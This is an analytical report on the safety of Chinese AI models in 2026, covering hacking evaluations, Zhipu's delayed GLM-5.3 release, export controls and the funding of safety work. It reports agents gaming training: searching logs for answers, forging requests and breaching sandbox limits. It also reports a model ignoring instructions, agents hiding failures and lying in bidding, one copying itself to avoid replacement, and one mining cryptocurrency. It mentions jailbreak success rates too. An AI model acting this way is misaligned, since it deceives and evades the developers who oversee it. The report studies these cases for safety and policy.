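Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, came out in August 2026 after a short delay for safety testing. The security company Irregular asked it to carry out 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

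Progress on this test was quick. Only two months earlier, Moonshot's Kimi K3 had become the first open model to complete a single scenario, according to Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*. The best American models were still far ahead, with nine out of ten for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and twelve out of twelve for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Irregular gave them similar but not identical tests, so the exact size of the lead is uncertain.

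Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, a public set of flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that the model built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's own Mythos Preview. On the same benchmark, CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% and Mythos Preview at 57.2%. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because CAISI counted partial progress and Anthropic counted complete exploits. Still, the gap with Mythos Preview seems to have narrowed a great deal from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, both Zhipu models.

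Mythos Preview had appeared in April, four months before GLM-5.3. AISI had warned that its July figures could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat that spring's big jumps. On this one benchmark, GLM-5.3 very nearly repeated them, with a lag at the short end of AISI's range. The US standards institute NIST, which houses CAISI, also estimated a lag of about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

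Realtid reports that GLM-5.3 refused openly harmful requests in Anthropic's tests, but complied in 64% of cases when the testers used a simple technique to get round its refusals.

Irregular found a different problem that is relevant to loss of control. In one experiment, testers explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to output code it had memorised, but it repeatedly did so and used the code to reach the right answer. A test that checked only the answer would have counted this as a success, and training that rewarded such answers could teach the model to break more rules.

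Memorised code also makes GLM-5.3's skill at finding flaws harder to measure. In a separate test whose rules did not forbid using such code, it played some part in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security. It sometimes gave the model an early clue and sometimes only supported a discovery the model had already made. Some of the model's apparent skill may therefore be recall. Irregular has seen the same thing in closed models.

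In September Reuters counted at least 20 studies and evaluations in which agents running on Chinese models had deceived people, concealed failures or tried to get round restrictions. The Straits Times reported no evidence that any such agent had escaped its operators' control. Such an escape would be far more serious than breaking a rule about memorised code. The studies are consistent with Concordia AI's finding that progress on loss of control had stalled.

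### How far the tests are comparable

The testers differ in their interests and in how they treated American models:

| Tester | Kind of organisation | Chinese models | Comparison with American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI | Beijing social enterprise | Several families, including DeepSeek and Qwen | Same platform and index |
| CAICT | Chinese state body | 15 coding models | None |
| AISI | British government | GLM-5.2, V4-Pro | Same cyber tests |
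| CAISI | US government | GLM-5.2, with other Chinese models for comparison | Same tests, with the companies' own safeguards on |
| SaferAI | Non-profit | GLM-5.2 | Same tests, one of them unfinished |
| Irregular | Security company | GLM-5.3 | Similar tests |
| Anthropic | Competing developer | GLM-5.3 | Its own models on the same benchmark |

Anthropic sells a rival product and benefits from the argument that powerful models should be available only through a company's own service. CAISI is part of the US government, which also has reasons to want American models to look better. But CAISI reported results in Zhipu's favour too. None of 31 public attacks made GLM-5.2 follow instructions planted in an email or document. CAISI also reproduced two of Zhipu's benchmark results to check that it was running the model properly. Testers with quite different interests agree on the main point, that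 GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 rarely refuse hacking work unless the request is openly malicious.

The way testers ran the models matters more. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, but it tested the American models through their companies' services, with any extra filters the companies used, so it was comparing a bare model with complete products. CAISI says its results might differ for people who use GLM-5.2 through Zhipu's own service, which may have filters that CAISI didn't test. The comparison is still the right one for anyone who downloads the model.

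The language of a test is another possible source of error. A model may refuse a request in English but answer it in Chinese, or the reverse, if its developer trained it mainly on examples in one language. CAISI doesn't specify a language in its descriptions of its safeguard tests. If a Chinese developer worked hardest on Chinese requests, its model could look worse in an English test than it would to most of its customers, although an attacker would choose whichever language worked better.

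### Why refusals matter less once the weights are public

All of these refusal rates describe a model as its developer released it, but an attacker who has downloaded the weights can change it. According to Kumari, Anthropic altered a copy of GLM-5.3 so that it refused less, and the copy could still do most of its normal tasks. CAISI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

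The Risk Index can hide this difference. In the simplified version, a strong model with a capability score of 80 and a safety score of 85 has an index of 12, and so does a weak model with scores of 15 and 20. If someone removes all the safeguards, the strong model's index rises to 80 and the weak model's only to 15. So for open-weight models, the capability score better indicates what a skilled attacker could eventually do. Concordia AI's early finding that open and closed models were about equally safe in most areas holds only if nobody tampers with the models.

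Closed models don't always refuse harmful requests either. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in reports from November 2026, puts the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one in ten would succeed is about 13% for the OpenAI model and 44% for Google's. But OpenAI and Google can spot those attempts and respond, which a developer can't do when its open-weight model runs on a private computer.

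Refusals in open models still prevent some misuse, because many people use these models through an app or a hosting company, and others lack the skill or patience to alter the weights. Resistance to hijacking keeps nearly all its value, because the person running the model wants that protection. GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than the other open-weight models CAISI tested, but not as well as the closed American ones.

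For the most dangerous abilities, tests before an open release should cover what the model can do when its refusals are removed. AISI regards the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, and estimated the gap at four to seven months.

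## What the labs report about their own incidents and release decisions

In August 2026, Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights because the model had become so good at hacking, which gave defenders about two extra weeks. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly justified delaying an open release on safety grounds (eWeek, *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, 2026). Between August and October, DeepSeek also described how its agents cheat during training, and Moonshot and ByteDance reportedly took steps of their own. Outsiders know about these cases mostly from the companies, which decide what to leave out.

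### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on Friday, August 14, and said it would spend two weeks testing and strengthening its safety and security controls. The model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, which came out in June, so all of its improvement over GLM-5.2 came from further training. Part of that training consisted of hacking tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

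In Zhipu's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for writing exploits, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. On CyberGym, which tests finding flaws, GLM-5.3 came first with 84.5%. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* argues that Zhipu wanted a model that was good at finding flaws, and ended up with one that was also much better at exploiting them than it had intended. If so, a developer can't test a base model once and rely on the result, because about two months of further training more than doubled the ExploitBench score.

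Zhipu had published no hacking results for GLM-5.2, so publishing these results before the weights was progress. The figures look fairly reliable, since the American testers at CAISI got a similar ExploitBench score for GLM-5.2. But high hacking scores also help advertise a model to security firms, and neither Axios nor eWeek reports any figures from Zhipu on how well its safeguards worked.

The delay applied only to the download. Customers could already use GLM-5.3 through Zhipu's servers, with subscriptions starting at $18 a month. Zhipu reserved the most sensitive exploit features for vetted security partners and said it had added safeguards to refuse malicious requests while allowing defensive testing. Delaying the download was sensible because, as Zhipu acknowledged, it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations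 to register for their most capable hacking models and have set no end date for this, whereas Zhipu's partner scheme served little purpose once anyone could download the weights.

On the day of the announcement, Zhipu also opened a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. It rated more than 1,000 of them critical or high, and said that the ledger listed only flaws that were already public. It also offered to scan open-source maintainers' code for bugs. The ledger later disappeared from Zhipu's website, where the company now says it will publish future findings through state vulnerability databases.

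Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) think tank, concludes that even labs that want to disclose information need the government's permission. Chinese rules dictate how companies disclose software flaws, so he is probably right about the cause of the removal, although he cites no order to Zhipu. The removal makes Zhipu's claim harder to check, because outsiders no longer have the whole list in one place.

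Zhipu released a smaller model from the same family, GLM-5.3 Flash, while the full model's weights were still unavailable. It published Flash's 320 billion parameters under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change them. Zhipu also confirmed that Flash was Ox Alpha, a popular model that customers of OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, had been using without knowing who made it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives no hacking scores for Flash, and it is unclear whether Zhipu put it through the same review. Flash may be much worse at hacking because it is smaller, in which case Zhipu had no reason to hold it back.

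Zhipu released the full weights after the delay. Neither Axios nor eWeek names a person or committee that decided on the delay, or a test result that would have made Zhipu extend it. A fixed period is also odd for a safety review, since testers might find a serious problem on the last day. Zhipu may have wanted time to finish safeguards it had already planned.

It is also unclear what the review changed. To show this, Zhipu would need to compare how the model responded to dangerous requests before and after the two weeks, and no such comparison is known. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's simulated attacks, so any improvement did not extend to that kind of task.

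On August 17, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably speed up attacks. He had a commercial interest in saying so, and a month earlier his company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to investigate that attack because the safeguards on American models kept them from helping. Open models can therefore be useful to defenders, but this doesn't answer Brockman's objection, because attackers can download them too.

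### Moonshot's limits and ByteDance's department

In late October, Concordia AI reported that Moonshot was restricting the use of Kimi for cyber offence. Limits on Moonshot's own service would not affect the copies of Kimi K3 that people have downloaded since the summer.

Kimi K3 is also a less capable attacker than GLM-5.3. In July, the American and British institutes jointly tested it on 41 ExploitBench tasks. It never ran arbitrary code on the target, which is the most serious outcome, while the most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on 20 tasks on average. Moonshot may therefore have acted before its model became as dangerous as the most capable ones.

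ByteDance's new department for AI data and safety is harder to assess, because most of its reported work is on training data. According to TechNode, the department grew out of a team formed in 2023 that had served TikTok, the Seed model developers and Dola, the overseas version of the Doubao chatbot. Colville wrote in October that ByteDance was expanding its AI safety testing. That report is better evidence of safety work than the department's name, but a published test result would be much stronger.

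According to Elbalad, an Egyptian news site that summarised a Reuters investigation, Alibaba, Zhipu and Xiaomi have also started setting up internal safety evaluation teams. The claim seems to come from two unnamed people familiar with Chinese laboratories. If it is correct, some companies are adding staff before they have results to show, which is normal.

### How DeepSeek's agents cheat

DeepSeek has published the most detailed account of reward hacking, or earning a high score without doing the task as intended. Colville gives an early example from 2016, when OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and scored it on points. The agent beat human players' scores by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same three targets instead of finishing the race.

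Today's agents have many more ways to cheat. DeepSeek trains them in sandboxes where they can edit files and run programs. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one unit of the company's system has about 160 machines and runs around 3 million sandboxes a day. For example, an agent might have to repair a program, and the system would score the repair by running tests. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, so if an agent passes by finding the answer in a leftover file, the model learns to look for leftover files.

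DeepSeek's agents searched system logs for answers and sent forged user requests. Some tried to replace a basic system program to get past checks. Others found existing solutions outside the sandbox through services meant for downloading software components. Colville notes that DeepSeek's model reached code on GitHub this way, though it had no permission to access the site.

After DeepSeek restricted access to certain files, an agent tried to reach their contents indirectly, damaging the file system and forcing it to shut down. This is a small example of how a loss of control might begin, since the agent tried to get around a restriction that its developers had added specifically to stop it. But Huang and colleagues do not report that the agent gained access to the files, and the damage they describe was to DeepSeek's own system.

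Some agents caused damage without cheating. One searched an entire disk and triggered a bug that crashed the operating system. Another crashed its own environment during a hacking exercise by running the attack there instead of on the target. A company that looked only for malicious behavior would miss these failures.

DeepSeek's countermeasures mostly limit what an agent can reach:

- **Files and internal channels.** The system blocks access to logs and to the channels that carry users' requests, even if the agent has full administrator rights inside its sandbox.
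- **Networks.** Each task has a list of permitted destinations. An agent might be able to download Python components but not JavaScript ones, and the list can change as the task moves from one stage to the next.
- **Leftover answers.** DeepSeek uses agents to build many of the training tasks. They work under different accounts from the agents that later attempt the tasks, and the system deletes their leftover data before saving a task.

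These measures may also reduce the model's tendency to cheat, because an agent gets no reward for a trick that fails. But Huang and colleagues write that no single mechanism can prevent all misbehaviour, that their access controls solve only part of the problem, and that checking an agent's final answer can't reliably show whether it solved the task as intended.

DeepSeek does not publish the numbers that would show whether its controls on misbehaviour work. Its experiments measure how much time, memory and disk traffic the system saves, but exclude those controls. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), its report on the model, describes attempts at reward hacking as frequent but gives no rate. If DeepSeek published the share of training runs with a detected attempt, before and after it added the controls, other developers could judge whether to copy them.

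Even so, the paper is valuable because it names failures that embarrassed DeepSeek and explains the defences in enough detail for another company to build something similar. DeepSeek had good commercial reasons to do this work, since cheating spoils the training and crashes waste computing time. Its reasons for publishing are less obvious, and it deserves some credit for doing so.

### What the other companies admit

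Colville reviewed the technical papers Chinese labs published in 2026 and found the same basic problem at every company he looked at. Xiaomi, Zhipu and DeepSeek all reported agents that used the network access they were given to look for answers outside the test. Moonshot said Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its systems in early testing because more capable agents "explore more aggressively".

Moonshot did not say whether its agent tended to leave the sandbox to look for answers. The American start-up Frontier Security tested this in August with a faulty sandbox that allowed access to a list of websites, and Kimi K3 went straight to GitHub. Colville considers MiniMax the most opaque. It has written openly about reward hacking in mathematical proofs and in training chatbots, but has not said whether its agents try to leave their sandboxes.

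In late September, Alibaba published a comparison of its Qwen3.8 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Zhipu. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try to leave its sandbox to look for answers, and Qwen3.8 also tried. Alibaba did not measure whether the attempts succeeded. It competes with the other three companies and so has an interest in the results, although it did report its own model's attempts.

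No Chinese company's paper in Colville's review describes an agent that broke out of a properly secured sandbox or caused a security incident in someone else's systems, and he knows of no outside evaluator that has found such a case. This is evidence against a large hidden problem in the models outsiders can test, but weaker evidence about what happens during training, which only the developer can observe.

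### Whose experiments Reuters found

Reuters' count of at least 20 studies of misbehaving agents on Chinese models comes from a broader review of more than 200 documents, which AsiaOne's *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026) published on September 30. Most of the cases were controlled experiments, and many of the researchers had set out to provoke failures. Some of the agents' developers were not Chinese. The cases in The Straits Times' *China’s AI agents can lie and scheme*, another copy of the report, include these:

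| Who reported it | Model or agent | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beihang and Peking universities, the University of Nottingham Ningbo China and 360 AI Security Lab | Qwen3-Max-Preview, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Kimi-K2 | Made at least one false claim in 84% to 88% of simulated bidding sessions |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology | 11 agents on Chinese and American models | Hid failures by guessing, swapping sources or making up results and files |
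| Fudan University | An agent on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Copied itself after learning that it would be replaced |
| ROME's own developers | ROME, an agent linked to Alibaba | Connected to an outside machine and mined cryptocurrency |
| DeepSeek | Its own agents in training | Looked for answers in forbidden places and forged requests |

In the bidding experiment, each agent knew what its product could do and what the customer wanted. When the researchers let the agents learn from earlier rounds, deception rose by 12 to 20 percentage points for the three Chinese models. American models gave similar results, so the finding is weak evidence about Chinese developers in particular. It is still relevant to China because government guidance from May lists bidding and tendering among the possible uses of AI agents.

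Researchers who studied hidden failures told Reuters that these differed from hallucination because the agents had information showing that the task had failed but still presented a result. A business could run into this problem with an ordinary report or spreadsheet long before any agent tried to escape.

University researchers and the Shanghai laboratory reported the first three cases in the table, and the developers themselves reported the last two. ROME came closest to an actual incident. It connected to the outside machine and used Alibaba's computing power for cryptocurrency without being told to do either. Security systems detected the activity and stopped it, and there was no evidence that ROME had established itself on the other machine. The case therefore only narrowly fits Colville's finding that no lab has reported an agent breaking out of a well-secured sandbox.

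Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an American group that studies how to control AI systems, told Reuters that the Chinese models showed the same warning signs as American ones but were less capable and not yet particularly dangerous. He expects their misbehaviour to become harder to handle as they improve.

### Whom a company has to tell

China's 2025 rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents require organisations to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. An escaped agent that damaged another company's systems would presumably count as serious. It is much less clear whether DeepSeek would have had to report the incident in which its agent brought down a file system, since DeepSeek was apparently the only victim.

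The United States has no comprehensive federal requirement to disclose AI incidents to the public either. OpenAI and Anthropic still published accounts of several incidents in 2026, so the lack of a legal requirement alone can't explain why Chinese companies have published none on that scale. Chinese companies may have had nothing comparable to report. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, suggested in September that Chinese developers might have to make further advances before they had such incidents.

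Xu's explanation is plausible for now. In July, CAC officials told a foreign diplomat that Kimi K3 was three to six months behind the leading American models. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face the same month. If Chinese agents lag by about the same amount, they would become capable of something similar between October 2026 and January 2027. If Chinese labs still reported no such incidents after that, a lack of ability would be harder to accept as the reason.

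The public might not hear about incidents at Chinese labs. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters that nobody outside knows whether China has had an incident like OpenAI's, because companies might not report it publicly. In the OpenAI case, the news came first from the victim, Hugging Face. A Chinese victim would also report to the authorities and might say nothing in public, so outsiders could hear from neither the lab nor the victim. Colville adds that many Chinese labs have no whistleblower policy, and that public information about emergencies in China has declined under Xi Jinping.

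Reporting an escape to the authorities still has some value, because the regulator can warn other developers without publishing a method for others to copy. But neighbouring countries, foreign companies and people who run the same open-weight model would have to rely on that regulator to pass on the warning.

### What the export controls mean for open weights

Zhipu decided for itself when to release GLM-5.3. The export controls that two Chinese ministries proposed on October 16 could give the government a part in such decisions. They would ban the export of 14 listed technologies and require a licence for the other 26, according to The National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026). Comments closed on November 15. Two days later, the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal still described the list as a draft, though exporters already had to register.

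A large model's weights and other core technology would need a licence if the model met any one of three conditions:

1. **Training computation.** The developer used at least 10²⁶ basic arithmetic operations to train it. No released Chinese model is estimated to have reached this level, and the largest used about a fifth as much.
2. **Size.** It has at least two trillion parameters. ChinaTalk names four Chinese models that do: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8.
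3. **Ranking.** It is among the world's top ten in public evaluations of performance, usage, safety, training efficiency or some other quality.

A model can meet one of the first two conditions without meeting the other because Chinese developers often build models that use only a small share of their parameters at a time. GLM-5.3, for example, has 753 billion parameters but uses 40 billion for each piece of text it processes. This saves computation, so a very large Chinese model may be well below the first threshold. A company could also avoid the second by keeping its model just below two trillion parameters.

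The third condition is the broadest, and the draft doesn't say which public rankings count, though they often disagree. A model could need a licence because it ranked in the top ten for safety, even if it was mediocre at everything else. None of the three conditions is based on how much harm a model could do, unlike the proposed ban on AI that can hack, escape or copy itself.

AI that finds software flaws would need a licence, and AI that is highly successful at running malicious code would fall under the export ban. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 is good at both finding and exploiting flaws. In August, Zhipu published the model's hacking scores and used them to promote it. If a high score could later bring a model under the ban, companies would have a reason to keep their scores private or not run the tests. The ministries could reduce this problem by requiring the tests and accepting results only from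 an outside evaluator.

The AI entries also seem to leave out biological weapons. Colville's summary includes hacking, escape and self-replication, but no measure of how well a model could help someone make a pathogen. The biotechnology part of the same announcement would ban exports of certain methods for modifying pathogens, including some that give them new abilities, without the exceptions available for other biotechnology. So the ministries considered dangerous biology but apparently did not connect it with AI models.

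Open release would probably continue under these rules. The exemption for technology already in the public domain covers existing downloads of Kimi K3. For new releases, a spokesperson suggested that a company with an automatic licence could export as soon as it had reported. Colville points out that China has never had automatic licences for technology. Automatic licences for goods usually take ten working days, about as long as Zhipu held back GLM-5.3.

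*How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) notes that foreign customers could keep using Chinese models through apps and other online services without a licence. Installing a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export, but a Chinese company that owned the servers might get an automatic licence, according to The Straits Times.

It is less certain what a company must do today to publish new weights, so companies have to judge for themselves. The duty to register covers licensing Chinese technology for use abroad, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal list model weights as an example. Publishing weights under an open licence looks similar but involves no contract with a particular foreign customer. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which, according to ChinaTalk, may refer to open release.

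Four days after the announcement, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, software that makes AI models run more efficiently. Colville thinks the draft could cover it, because it speeds up a DeepSeek model that was then the most used on OpenRouter. It isn't publicly known whether DeepSeek registered DeepInfer. ChinaTalk also warns that companies have a reason to release their largest models before the final rules take effect. A measure meant partly to prevent misuse could therefore lead to hastier releases for a few months.

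In July, lab leaders told Alvin Wang Graylin, a contributor to a report from Shanghai, that the government had not pressed them to close their models. But Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported the same month that officials were considering limits on exports of advanced models. Graylin thought the labs might not have been told, officials might disagree, or the limits might be narrower than a general move to closed weights. The October draft best fits the last explanation.

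Whatever the ministries intend, they would gain a way to delay or block a particular release. An automatic licence would not require anyone to review a safety test before the weights are released. But the government would know about the release in advance, and could later require a test result in the application.

### How much a few cases can show

Four of the nine leading developers took or reportedly took some new step between mid-August and late October. Few Chinese releases come with safety results, so this is more than the published record would suggest. But the period is short, and AI safety newsletters tend to cover the companies that act. The other five may have taken no new steps, or may have taken some without publicizing them.

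The cause is hard to identify because several events that could have influenced Zhipu or Moonshot happened close together. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and Xi called for better measures against loss of control the same month. In August, Axios reported that the Trump administration seemed to be considering rules for open models, which would matter to Chinese companies with customers abroad. A company frightened by one incident may also relax again once it is no longer in the news.

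The known steps also concentrate on hacking and on agents that cheat, both of which give companies a business reason to act. An agent that cheats ruins a training run, and a model that hacks well attracts worried governments as well as customers. No Chinese developer is known to have similarly delayed a model because of what it could do in biology. If developers managed only the risks they already have a business reason to manage, they would leave out biological risks, which are among the worst.

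Zhipu's next flagship will be a better test of its release policy than GLM-5.3 was. If Zhipu delays that model too, says which test results would extend the delay, and publishes what the review changed, the August decision will look like the start of a policy. If the next model is better at hacking and Zhipu releases its weights on the first day, the two-week delay in August was probably an exception.

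## Money, careers and computing power for safety work

Chinese developers may do little about severe risks because few people get paid to work on them. In an essay ChinaTalk published on October 5, 2026, Nick Corvino argues that a shortage of money holds back AI safety in China more than a lack of concern does, and says independent groups have "basically no money". Some people at Chinese labs say American chip controls have made computing power too scarce for proper safety testing.

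### Why Chinese billionaires don't pay for it

In the United States, a few wealthy donors supported AI safety researchers when hardly anyone else took them seriously. Corvino points out that one or two interested billionaires could do the same in China, which has plenty of them:

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Billionaires | 539 | 989 |
| Their combined wealth | $2.2 trillion | $8.4 trillion |
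| Charitable donations | $21 billion (2023) | $557 billion |
| Share from individuals | 22% | 67% |
| Share from companies | 77% | 7% |

American billionaires' combined wealth is nearly four times that of Chinese billionaires, but American charities receive 27 times as much as Chinese ones. Individual Americans give about 80 times as much as individuals in China. This matters because one convinced person can fund an unusual idea that a company would probably reject. The two charity totals may not be fully comparable, since the Chinese one covers money and goods given to social organisations and Red Cross bodies, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

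The 2016 Charity Law requires Chinese charities to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision. It followed years of fast growth and corruption scandals. Corvino thinks the government wanted private money for schools, hospitals and poverty relief, but did not want charities to become an independent political force. He cites Article 4, which puts charity work under the Communist Party's leadership, as part of the 2016 law, but EconoTimes reports that a 2023 amendment added that language.

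Chinese donors mostly give to established causes. In 2023, health received 37% of donations and education 25%, while scientific research got about 10%, or 14.6 billion yuan (roughly $2 billion). Corvino estimates that Western donors give between $250 million and $600 million a year to AI safety. Matching that would take roughly 12% to 30% of Chinese donations to science.

The law explains the lack of independent watchdogs better than the lack of research money. A new charity that wanted to criticise Alibaba's releases or campaign for a pause would probably struggle to get approval. A gift to a university's safety laboratory should be much easier to make, because education and science are approved causes and Xi has called for work on loss of control. Few billionaires, if any, seem to have made such a gift. The shortage of research money may therefore be partly due to rich people in China not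 being very worried about AI. If so, Corvino's distinction between money and concern doesn't fully hold.

### Foreign donors

China restricts foreign money more tightly. Under the Overseas NGO Law, also from 2016, a foreign non-profit can run or finance activities in China only if it registers an office there or files temporary activities through a Chinese partner. Public-security authorities oversee the system. Money for a temporary project must pass through the partner's bank account, and the partner must keep separate books for it.

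The law seems to have had a large effect. Shawn Shieh, a researcher at the British charity ODI, found that many Chinese non-profits once got 80% to 90% of their funding from abroad. In the years after the law, they got about the same share from Chinese sources.

It is unclear how much foreign money reaches AI safety work in China. Corvino expects Western funding for AI safety to pass $1 billion a year by 2027, as Anthropic and OpenAI go public and make more people rich enough to give. But he doubts that Beijing would let Chinese organisations take much of this money, even if it fully accepted the case for reducing AI risks.

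A large foreign grant could also harm the group that accepted it. Labenz, the American podcaster who visited China in July 2026, heard that some people there see AI safety as a Western scheme to slow China down, according to The Cognitive Revolution. He met nobody who said they believed this, but anyone who did could easily attack a Chinese researcher paid by an American donor.

### What the state and the companies spend

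Leia Wang, in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, reports that the Chinese state has committed hundreds of billions of yuan to AI ventures. No comparable total is known for safety research. Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, set up a £15 million fund for alignment research with grants of up to £1 million each, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62*. The Chinese state could easily afford a fund of that size, which would cost roughly 140 million yuan, less than 0.2% of what it has committed to AI ventures.

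The state pays for most Chinese safety work outside companies, so it largely decides what that work covers. The main state-backed institutes have other jobs besides safety, and the standards committee's AI safety group has few positions. Corvino calls their work very impactful, but he worries about ideas that officials don't yet consider important. A young American researcher can join a small non-profit and spend years on such an idea, whereas a Chinese researcher usually needs an established institution to support it first.

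Company spending is just as hard to measure, and the best recent figure is a count of jobs. In October 2026 Seed, ByteDance's model-development division, formed an Alignment and Preparedness team and began recruiting ten researchers for it, mostly in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. The News International's *China's ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive* reports that the team will audit models throughout development, automate security tests and prepare for future risks. The team also plans to have academic and other institutions independently validate its work. The new team is clearer evidence of work on severe risks than ByteDance's new data and safety department.

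Ten researchers could run a serious set of tests. ByteDance was reportedly discussing spending up to $70 billion on AI in 2026, and ten salaries would be a tiny fraction of that.

### Careers outside the companies

Corvino, who used to live in Beijing, calls AI safety in China "more of a hobby". He met talented people there who wanted careers in the field, but their options were poorly funded PhDs or one of a handful of posts, and they were still expected to get a "real" job eventually. In San Francisco or London, a graduate who wants to work on AI risk can find a well-paid job doing so.

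The lack of donations hasn't stopped research from growing, because universities pay for it. EconoTimes reports that Concordia AI counted 57 papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. It also counted 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities. The shortage seems to affect who does the work. A professor already has a salary and students, while someone who wants to spend two years investigating companies' safety claims needs an employer who will pay for it.

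Academic careers also influence which topics researchers choose. Labenz found Chinese safety work less speculative than American work and more concerned with reliability and protecting minors. He asked one professor who had published a lot on AI safety whether colleagues talked over lunch about their estimates of the chance of doom. The professor seemed surprised that Americans did. The professor's colleagues also avoided *AI 2027*, a well-known American scenario about runaway AI and rivalry with China, because they considered it "too political".

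This influence has limits. Chinese academics have studied whether models can copy themselves and whether they behave differently when they notice a test, though neither is a safe, conventional subject. Universities seem to leave room for research on severe risks in general. But a professor who needs companies' cooperation, or wants them to hire his students, seems to have little reason to publicly accuse a company of releasing a dangerous model.

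Tsinghua University's College of AI launched an AI safety hub in July 2026. Speakers at the launch said they wanted it to resemble Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London, two centres where safety researchers from different organisations work together. The hub plans to send students abroad and bring in foreign researchers. It could create more careers in safety, though they would still begin inside a university.

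### Selling safety as a service

A safety researcher can also work for a company that sells safety services. Demand comes mainly from the CAC's review of AI services before launch. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* counts more than 6,000 filings. An applicant needs a safety report of over 100 pages, a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms, and a model that answers sensitive questions acceptably. The *Wall Street Journal* found that companies prepare with 20,000 to 70,000 test questions.

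At the cheap end of the market, vendors on the shopping site Taobao prepare the paperwork. ChinaTalk's writer contacted several of them, posing as a student start-up that had adapted Alibaba's Qwen. They quoted between 15,000 and 80,000 yuan ($2,000 to $11,000) for a full filing. One promised to write the documents in 15 working days and give a full refund if the regulator rejected the filing. A vendor that keeps its fee only if the model is approved has little reason to look for dangers the regulator hasn't asked about.

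Larger firms offer a wider range of safety services. RealAI, where Zhang Bo is chief scientist, sells content filters, monitoring after launch, and tests that attack models to find their weaknesses. It also researches interpretability and loss of control. BotSmart tests for "ideological alignment" and uses its own model to judge the output of others. Baidu, ByteDance and NetEase have added similar services to their cybersecurity businesses. Zhipu has said publicly that it uses NetEase to assess its models for dangerous capabilities before release. Chinese companies without the staff to do this kind of testing can therefore buy it.

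Nobody outside these firms knows how much of their income comes from work on severe risks. RealAI wouldn't tell ChinaTalk how many customers it had. BotSmart claims that China's AI safety market exceeded 89 billion yuan in 2024 and could reach 242 billion by 2028, with annual growth of 22.3%. These figures are inconsistent, because growth from 89 to 242 billion in four years would be about 28% a year. ChinaTalk also doubts the forecast, partly because regulators have mostly asked about political and social content.

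A rule requiring tests for biological weapons or loss of control could change this market quickly, since the larger firms already have some of the necessary skills. But it would not make them independent critics, because a testing firm that publishes its customers' bad results will soon lose customers, unless the rule requires publication.

### Graylin's conversations in Shanghai

The claim about computing power comes mainly from Alvin Wang Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, he talked to leaders of Chinese labs, engineers and other practitioners, and contacts close to the regulators. He summarised what he heard in his part of the report he wrote with colleagues.

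Several of the people Graylin cites argued that if the United States really cared about safety, it would let China have more computing power, because labs short of resources are more likely to cut corners. Graylin doesn't name these people or say how many there were, so they could all be from one company. He also doesn't say whether any of them ran safety tests or had seen one cancelled for lack of chips.

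Anonymous conversations are worth taking seriously because people often speak more freely when they won't be named. But readers can't check how much the speakers know or ask them for details. Even lab leaders can lack relevant information, as they may have when they told Graylin that they felt no pressure to close their models.

The rest of Graylin's account shows that the speakers had an interest in looser controls. Their most frequent request was for Washington to remove Chinese companies from its sanctions and export-control lists. They also wanted access to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. China had also used the 2024 AI talks in Geneva to press for looser chip controls. The claim about safety testing could still be true, but it needs support from someone with less to gain, or from evidence about the costs themselves.

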